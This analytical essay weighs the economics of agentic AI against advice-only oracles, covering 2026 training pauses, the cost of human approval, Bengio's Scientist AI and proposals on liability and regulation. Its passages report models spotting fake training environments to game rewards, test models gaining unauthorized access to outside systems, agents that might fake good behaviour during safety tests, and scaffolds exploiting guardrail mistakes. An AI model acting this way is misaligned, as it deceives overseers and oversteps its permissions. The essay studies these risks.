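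That last correction can still matter a great deal, because some faults appear only in use. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks that might earn a better reward there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure, missed by pre-release tests, in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had learned. A strict ban would prevent an adviser's makers from using its failures in this way.

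### The cost of training agents in 2026

Agents also fail in damaging ways. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during evaluations. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

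OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause and says the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest training run restarted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers that company's pauses, including one before the July incidents. OpenAI stopped training again in September, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes its statement on resuming.

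| Company | What it stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the environments used to train its production models | About a month from April | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could review or fix them |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | To secure research systems and extend monitoring |
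| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | To set stricter safety and security requirements first |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 | To build automatic monitoring for them |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | A research model had gained limited internet access |

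Neither company has published the cost of these pauses, but even a partial pause could be expensive. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Anthropic spends about $108 million a day on computing and infrastructure. If a pause left 5% of that capacity idle for three weeks, the company would waste over $110 million, more than the simulator budget in the worked example. The real loss may be smaller, because a company can often use the computers for something else, or larger, if the pause delays a product's release.

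Other costs continue after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, which would add as much as 40 cents to a $2 episode. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features while it did so. An adviser that only writes text and has no tools during training would avoid much of this expense. But its makers would need to be strict about withholding tools, since an adviser that runs code to check its answers can cause the same trouble as an agent.

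Faulty environments add to the cost of training advisers too. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. In a set of 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each, at least $2 million would go to faulty tasks. Training on faulty environments can also lead to harmful behavior. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the resulting model would take harmful actions in simulated tests to succeed at its task.

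After the September pause, OpenAI barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents trained under that rule depend more on simulated environments, so they lose part of their advantage over advice-only AI. Their developers can still learn from customers after release.

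### How the cost differs between fields

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of training the same system to the same standard with and without feedback from its users. The prices and experiments suggest only whether training without that feedback costs more or less in each field.

The difference should be smallest where answers can be checked without a user. An adviser on mathematics or code can test its proofs and programs as cheaply as an agent can, and a forecaster can check its predictions against the weather or the news. Under a ban on advice feedback, these systems lose little except knowledge of what their users find helpful. An adviser without tools might even be cheaper to train than an agent, once the cost of monitoring and pausing the agent is included.

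For everyday consumer advice, learning from users is far cheaper, because millions of people react within minutes at almost no cost to the company. Simulated people are a poor substitute for them, so the ban is most expensive for the developer in this field. It also protects users most here, because training on their approval most easily rewards flattery.

The extra cost of training an adviser is harder to judge in medicine. Developers of an agent that treats patients could not experiment on them freely either, and they too would have to pay for records, simulated cases and trials. Results take weeks or years, so nobody could retrain the agent on them every five hours. The adviser's extra training cost may therefore be modest, though any error left in it could cost far more than the simulator.

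Live feedback on advice about a career or a government policy is slow and hard to interpret, and no developer can buy a simulator known to be accurate enough. Spending more would not give either kind of system reliable feedback on the long-term effects of its advice. An agent or adviser that learned from users could still find out quickly whether they were pleased, which is easy to measure but is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

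## Why companies prefer agents, and what could change that

A company that finds the ban on advice feedback too expensive could drop the ban and keep selling advice, so premise 6 also needs a reason why a system that acts would be worth more than one that only gives advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that customers would rather have a task done than be told how to do it, and that being able to act also makes a system better at learning and prediction.

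### The price of waiting for a person

Branwen's economic argument is that advice is only a step toward what people want, and a person has to do the rest. A driver who asks for a route wants to arrive, preferably without driving. An investor who gets a stock tip that is useful for only a few microseconds would rather have the profit.

As AI improves, the human overseer becomes the slowest part of the process. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step can save no more than the time that step used to take. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

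The same thing happens in slower work. Suppose an office task takes a person 50 minutes, plus 10 minutes for approval. The person spends 30 of the 50 minutes deciding what to do and 20 doing it, such as filling in forms and sending messages. In this example, an AI system does either part of the work 100 times faster.

| Arrangement | Minutes per task | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 60 | None |
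| An adviser decides, and people approve and carry out the plan | 30.3 | 2.0-fold |
| An agent does the work, and a person approves every task | 10.5 | 5.7-fold |
| An agent does the work, and a person approves one task in ten | 1.5 (average) | 40-fold |
| An agent does the work without approval | 0.5 | 120-fold |

If a customer insists on approving every task, even an infinitely fast agent could achieve only a sixfold gain, so a faster model helps little. A customer who drops approval gets 21 times as much done.

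These figures measure the time each task takes, which is decisive in trading but matters less when tasks are independent. The agent finishes 120 tasks an hour and a reviewer can approve six, so 20 reviewers could keep up with it. At $60 an hour each, their wages would come to $10 a task. By OpenAI's estimate, automatic monitoring would add about 40 cents to a task that uses $2 of computing. A company therefore has a strong reason to replace the reviewers with software, even if it wants every task checked.

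Whether human approval is worth $10 per task depends on the mistakes reviewers would catch. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of tasks and reviewers catch 80% of those mistakes, approval pays for itself when a mistake costs more than $625. If a better model makes a serious mistake in only 0.1% of tasks, a mistake has to cost more than $12,500. Approval therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, except where a single mistake can be very expensive.

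Reviewers may also become less useful. Branwen gives the example of advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the work to the program but still improved its results by choosing among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the openings.

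Chess suits this argument unusually well because a program can play millions of games against itself and everyone can see who won. In the hospital, a doctor who overrules the adviser may know something missing from the patient's file, and nobody finds out for months who was right. Branwen accepts that unusual situations, regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he still expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools.

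Companies have behaved much as he predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want agents and investors are excited about them. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft, Google and xAI also promoted agents in 2025.

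This is good evidence about what companies expect to sell, but much weaker evidence that agents earn more than advisers. Many products fall between agents and advisers. Cursor's Composer edits a user's code without waiting for approval, but the user can discard the edits. The user saves the time of typing the changes but still has to read or test them, so the gain is closer to the 5.7-fold row of the table than to the 120-fold row.

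### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do everything a tool can. Where actions are unhelpful, it can behave like the tool, and where they help, it can do better. If T is the set of policies open to a tool and A is the larger set open to an agent, then

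value of the best policy in A ≥ value of the best policy in T,

because adding options can't lower the maximum.

Branwen attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn where it should stop acting, and its horizon has to be long enough for the exploration to pay off. Suppose a company handles 100 kinds of task. In 50 of them, acting earns $1 more per task than advising. In the other 50, acting causes damage and loses $3 per task. The agent needs 20 tries at each kind to find out which it is, so it loses 50 × 20 × $3, or $3,000, before it stops acting where it does harm. With n tasks of each kind, where n is at least 20, its total advantage over the adviser in dollars is

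50n − 3,000.

The agent does better overall only if the company has more than 60 tasks of each kind. The early losses matter little to a firm that handles thousands, but a hospital that sees a rare illness twice a year would need at least 30 years to recover them.

The proof also treats the ability to act as free. But a company has to monitor and secure a system that could act, even on tasks where it only gives advice. If this costs 20 cents a task, the break-even point rises from 60 tasks of each kind to 100. At 50 cents, the agent never breaks even. Some of the cost of the 2026 training pauses was of this type. Distrust can also reduce revenue, because the seller can't earn the extra dollar from any customers who refuse to let an agent into their accounts.

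Also, the comparison is between the best possible agent and the best possible tool, but training doesn't reliably find either. A larger set of policies contains more bad ones as well as more good ones, so a developer with a fixed budget may end up with a worse system by searching the larger set.

The same reasoning applies to feedback on advice. A developer can ignore records of users' reactions, so a system trained with access to those records should be able to match one trained without them. The proof therefore supports letting an adviser learn from its users as much as it supports letting it act, and it gives a company no reason to choose an agent over an adviser that learns from use.

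### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Branwen considers his second argument more important. He thinks AI systems learn and predict better when they can make choices about their own computation, and he finds such choices at every level of a neural network. Attention mechanisms let a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Adaptive computation lets it run longer on harder problems. Other methods let a program choose which examples to train on, how much to adjust the network after each one, or even the network's design. He cites Jeff Dean of Google, who suggested using machine learning anywhere engineers use rules of thumb to make decisions, including in compilers and in scheduling jobs on servers.

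An oracle can make nearly all of these choices too, because they happen inside a computer before anyone reads an answer. For example, a treatment adviser can spend more computing time on a puzzling patient and still only give advice. Branwen calls any system that makes such choices an "agent", but premise 6 is about systems that act in the world, so much of his evidence isn't relevant to it.

Branwen illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level and let it explore positions that had never come up in human games. Branwen calls the early version a tool and credits the improvement to acting. But AlphaGo played all those games in a perfect simulator, which an oracle's makers can use too, so the example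 supports using reinforcement learning in a simulator, not selling agents.

In another item on his list, he expects an image classifier to deliver more relevant results if users reward it for useful answers. This is advice feedback, which a company can collect from a system that only gives answers.

Agents' remaining advantage is that they can experiment in the real world, which includes choosing their own data. This matters a lot for a robot learning to grip things but little for a system that proves theorems. Branwen also concedes that his methods are harder to implement, can require much more computing and may need either more or less data. He expects them to win eventually, by a margin that grows as hardware improves and tasks become harder and more valuable. That forecast may well be right for robots and laboratories, but for most kinds of advice it supports premise 6 less than the approval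 bottleneck does.

### The case for narrow services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reaches the opposite economic conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Branwen summarizes it as an argument that narrow tools will win in the market despite the benefits of agency.

Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. Customers usually want a particular result, such as a translation or the design of a part, and a specialized service is easier to test and improve than a single system that does everything. New abilities come from developing new services, which AI can help with. On this view, a society could have AI that does almost any task without ever building one agent with broad, long-term goals.

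The treatment adviser could work this way, with one service to read scans, another to estimate the chance of recovery on each drug, and a third to check for dangerous combinations. The makers could test each service against its own records and find a fault in one more easily than a fault somewhere in a large model. A hospital might prefer this even if a general agent performed slightly better on average, because the hospital would know what it was buying.

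Drexler makes a strong case against a single all-purpose agent, but he doesn't show that customers will prefer advice. A service that books a flight or pays an invoice has a narrow task, but it still acts. If people have to pass results from one service to the next, each handover brings back the approval bottleneck. Software could do this instead, but then the collection of services begins to act as a single agent. Drexler's argument gives companies a reason to keep tasks short and separate, which reduces the need for long-horizon simulation, but not much reason to leave the last step to a person.

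### Stopping at oracles by agreement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered Branwen in a 2019 post, *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*. He assumed that researchers had worked out how to make oracles safe, honest and capable, and asked whether economic pressure would make that work pointless. He marked the post as low confidence, and in 2022 he added that it contained some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. Its arguments are still among the clearest in defense of oracles.

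Byrnes points out that competition threatens every safe design. An agent restricted to a low impact will achieve less than an unrestricted one, and an agent that defers to people will achieve less than one that pursues its goal directly. However good safe systems become, somebody will have an incentive to try a more powerful and less safe one. Society will therefore have to agree to stop at some point. He thinks it could stop at oracles, which could already help people develop new technology and think more clearly about their decisions.

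Byrnes also thinks it would be easier to stop at oracles than at cautious agents. A rogue employee could remove the code that makes a cautious agent ask for permission, whereas turning an oracle into an unrestricted agent should take more work. Restricting agents would require complicated definitions of how much impact is too much, while a rule allowing only oracles could be one sentence that outside auditors have some chance of checking: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at about human level or above.) He would apply the rule only to AGIs, not to ordinary robots and automation.

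If oracles turned out to be too weak, people could ask them for help designing stronger oracles or a safe agent. One commenter replied that an oracle able to answer such questions would already be so powerful that the hard part would be over. Byrnes also mentions the idea that oracles need to last only until AI has made all current thinking about the problem obsolete. He calls this a cop-out but sees "a kernel of truth" in it.

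Byrnes's point about competition is persuasive, because Branwen's argument would count against any safety measure that makes a company less competitive. But Byrnes still accepts premise 6 as a description of what companies will do if nobody restrains them. He is arguing about which agreement would be easiest to keep, and other commenters doubted that anyone could keep this one. People who are nominally in the loop may make little difference if they approve whatever appears on the screen. A company or government that has gained from every previous upgrade will also insist that the next one is still narrow AI, especially if its competitors are about to make the same upgrade. Byrnes granted that his comparison would not matter if both kinds of agreement were impossible.

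### Bengio's claim that safety need not cost more

Bengio, who leads the work on the Scientist AI, disputes that a safe design must be more expensive. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, he said he didn't expect the cost to be significantly different. Developers could use the same kinds of neural network, the same basic training algorithm and largely the same raw text, but would change the training objective and how they present the data. If the large companies found a better way to give models memory, for instance, the Scientist AI could use it too.

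Other ways of using the design would require different amounts of computing and money. Wiblin suggested that a company that added a Scientist AI to monitor its existing agent would need about twice as much computing, because it would have to train two equally capable models. Bengio called this roughly right, but he thinks the monitor could need less because it specializes in predicting harm. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. Adapting an existing model would be much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply.

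Bengio also believes that the Scientist AI could be more capable than current models, partly because a system that learns what causes what should cope better when circumstances change. Wiblin was skeptical, saying that if this were true, the companies would already be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that short-term competition kept the companies focused on small changes to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company losing under the existing approach might have more reason to gamble on a different one, which Bengio found plausible.

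The July 2026 paper has since supplied the mathematics, but it did not test how capable the system would be. LawZero plans to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare them with conventional models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to adapt larger models, but when the researchers fine-tuned publicly available models on almost anything, the models' benchmark scores fell. Bengio thinks this happened because the developers had fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks. An adapted Scientist AI could therefore score lower even if the new training objective had not made it less capable.

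His estimate also covers only the cost of training on a given body of data and leaves out the value of the feedback that the design gives up. Wiblin raised part of this problem when he recalled that earlier models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to be useful. Bengio answered that the Scientist AI could learn from records of what any agent did and what followed, including agents other than itself. Other agents' records would supply plenty of examples, but they may include none of the situations that the system's own mistakes would lead to. An adviser that copies good doctors has the same problem. If Bengio's design does cost more, the extra cost will probably come from training this kind of practical skill.

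### How cheaply a scaffold turns an oracle into an agent

Bengio also intends to compete in the market for agents. He explains that once an honest predictor exists, a scaffold can use it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal, reject any action that the guardrail flags as too dangerous, and carry out the best of the rest.

This requires little money or skill. Suppose a task has ten steps, with 20 possible actions at each, and the scaffold sends two questions about every action, one about success and one about harm, for a total of 400 questions. At an invented price of one cent per question, running the agent on this task costs $4, while training a predictor good enough to answer the questions may have cost billions. The technological barrier that Byrnes hoped for is therefore low wherever customers can send an oracle their own questions from a program. Byrnes himself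 wrote that the barrier was "probably not that high".

A customer could also leave out the question about harm. Bengio accepts that someone who wanted to do damage could remove the guardrail, and thinks preventing this will take international agreements as well as technical work.

A scaffold that searches for the best action can find a guardrail's mistakes, just as a search for the best plan can exploit a simulator's faults. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful shortcut in 100, the scaffold will choose that shortcut whenever it is the most effective way to reach the goal. Bengio proposes using the same network to plan and to judge harm, so that its developers can avoid training the planner to exploit the judge. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and the scaffold would reject actions when that estimate was low. By the time of the interview, Bengio had begun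 to work out guarantees for such an agent, but the theorem in the July paper excludes agents built around the predictor.

A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on LessWrong, describes a case in which someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be faster and more capable than anyone else involved, so for many goals the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues them.

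The hospital example makes it more plausible that an adviser would recommend becoming an agent. Doctors follow its recommendation of B only half the time, so letting it prescribe B directly would raise recoveries from 65 in 100 to 70. If someone asked it how to raise recoveries, "let me prescribe" could be an honest and correct answer. A commenter on the post objected that a tool told to do something and then stop would not turn itself into an agent. The reply was that a tool could suggest a plan that makes it an agent and then stop as instructed. Another commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seemed like a good idea. Tools are probably more likely to become agents this way, because it doesn't require a cunning plan from the tool.

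Even when people act on an oracle's answers, it differs from an agent in how it selects its outputs. An agent selects them for their effects, so it will change them if people start to react differently, whereas an oracle selects them by a standard such as accuracy, which in most cases doesn't depend on the reaction. A stronger claim goes too far by overlooking this difference. It holds that acting on an oracle's answers makes the oracle just as much of an agent as any other system, so people must either ignore it, which makes it useless, or accept all the dangers of an agent.

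Suppose the doctors do the opposite of whatever the adviser recommends. An adviser trained to get patients onto B would start recommending A. An adviser that only reports which treatment works better would still answer B, and the patients would end up on A. Self-fulfilling predictions, like those in the bank example, are an exception.

The distinction is harder to apply when the answer is a plan or a program. If someone asks an oracle for code to control a robot and installs it without reading it, the robot will pursue whatever goal the code serves, even though the oracle's only goal was to answer correctly. A scaffold goes further when it feeds the result of each action back to the predictor to get the next one. The combination is an agent, even though the predictor inside may still be an oracle. If someone blocks the agent's first attempt, it will look for another way, which makes agents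 both useful and dangerous.

For premise 6, this means that a company can train a system as an oracle and sell it as an agent. Customers who want tasks done give the company a reason to build a scaffold, but not to train the model on the effects of its own outputs. Commercial pressure could therefore lead a company to turn a design like Bengio's into an agent without training it on the results of its actions. But a deployed agent steadily produces records of which actions worked. A company that has those records, and whose competitors train on theirs, would need a firm rule to keep it from selecting the version with the best results.

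### Paying for the alternative

Public and charitable money can pay for development that no company would fund alone. The nonprofit LawZero said it had raised over US$35 million by August 2025 (LawZero, 2025). In the April interview, Bengio gave about the same figure for philanthropy and expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions soon. The chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, but LawZero (2026) did not state their value.

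The largest commitment came on September 16, 2026, when LawZero announced up to C$300 million (somewhat over US$200 million) from Canada and Germany. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada will provide C$150 million and Germany €100 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing center in Canada.

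This is a lot of money for a nonprofit but very little compared with what the leading companies spend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends about $108 million a day on computing and infrastructure, and at that rate the whole government commitment would last about two days. It is also well short of the billions that Bengio thinks a full-scale model would need. In a summary of the interview, Wiblin mentions critics who fear that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter because the frontier is advancing so quickly and costs so much to match.

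Bengio thinks the money is enough for a proof of concept, which he hopes will persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest. If the proof of concept succeeds, a company that adopts the design will save the cost of inventing it and know more about whether it works. The funding doesn't change what customers will pay for a system that acts. Nor is it meant to keep oracles out of scaffolds, since LawZero itself plans to move from a predictor to a guardrail and then to an agent. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the project as essentially a babysitter for other AIs. If it works well, it could make ordinary agents safer and therefore more attractive to buyers.

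### Making companies pay for their agents' mistakes

Liability affects whether a company keeps its reviewers. In the office example, a better agent made a serious mistake in one task in 1,000, and a reviewer who cost $10 a task caught four in five of those mistakes. Suppose each mistake does $50,000 of damage, but the company has to pay only $5,000 of it. Approval then saves the company an average of $4 a task, less than the reviewer costs, so it would dismiss the reviewers. If it had to pay for all the damage, approval would save it $40 a task, and it would keep them.

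Ordinary law already makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause, but an injured person often has to prove fault, which is difficult when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes stricter rules in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and would make those responsible for them liable without proof of fault. Systems that lacked one of these properties would face lighter rules, which would give companies a reason to build tools.

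An oracle could have two of the three properties, and a scaffold would add the third, autonomy. If only the scaffold's operator were liable for harm, an AI company could avoid liability by selling answers and leaving its customers to write the scaffolds. Aguirre's proposal would make the responsible parties jointly liable, so that an injured person could recover the whole loss from any of them. The oracle's developer would then have a reason to control what its customers build.

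If a doctor approves every recommendation from an AI adviser, its makers can argue that the doctor is liable for its mistakes. This makes advisers cheaper to sell, but partly by shifting the cost of those mistakes to the people who follow their advice.

### Requiring people to oversee or approve

A rule that a person must approve every action would remove most of an agent's speed advantage. In the table above, an agent that needs no approval is about 61 times as fast as an adviser whose users carry out its plans, but an agent that needs approval for every task is only 2.9 times as fast. The adviser's makers could hope to make up the remaining difference with lower monitoring costs or greater trust.

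European law requires less than this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. In most cases, people don't have to approve each action in advance, so a company could comply with an agent that works alone while a trained employee watches and can intervene. The Act is law, but these duties have not yet taken effect.

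The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. A system that sorts job applications can be high-risk whether it rejects candidates itself or only recommends whom to reject. An oracle inside a scaffold would face much the same duties as any other agent used for the same purpose, and an oracle without a scaffold might gain no exemption. This avoids an obvious loophole, but a company also can't escape the duties just by building a system that only gives advice.

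### Easier rules for advice that a professional can check

American medical law favors advice. Congress has excluded certain software from regulation as a medical device if it supports a health professional's decision and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published non-binding guidance on how it interprets the conditions.

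This could let the makers of a treatment adviser avoid a regulatory review that the makers of an agent would have to go through. The saving might exceed the adviser's extra training cost, since one trial in the earlier example cost $3 million. But the adviser would have to give its reasons, and a low-bandwidth oracle's answers are too short to include them, so makers who limit an oracle's output to make it safer could lose the exemption.

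A scaffold that prescribed the drug itself would fall outside the exclusion, because no professional would be making the decision. A scaffold that prepares the prescription and waits for the doctor to click "accept" is harder to classify. The doctor still formally decides, but if the click takes two seconds, the doctor has probably not reviewed the prescription, and a rule meant to reward checkable advice would in effect reward an agent.

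### Limits on long-term planning

Some researchers would forbid the most dangerous agents instead of making them more expensive. In the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose that governments should not permit developers to build long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability. They are most worried about such agents when they are trained by reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way may find that the best way to secure its reward is to take control away from people, and a sufficiently capable one might also recognize a safety test and behave well until it was over.

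A ban of this kind would remove the most capable long-horizon agents from the market, so an adviser wouldn't have to compete with them. It would still allow short-horizon agents, including many that answer customers or edit code. These are the easiest agents for developers to get feedback on without a simulator.

Whether regulation would cover a scaffold depends on how it defines a long-term planning agent. Cohen and colleagues describe one as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long time. Taken literally, this covers a scaffold that uses an oracle to score two-year plans and follows the best one. Nobody trained the oracle by reinforcement learning, so a regulator who looked only at training would miss the scaffold. The definition might even cover an adviser that only prints the plan.

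Byrnes's rule about pixels on a screen has the opposite weakness. It would forbid any scaffold that passed an advanced oracle's answers straight to other software, even for the shortest task, but would let a person spend all day copying those answers into the same software by hand without reading them.
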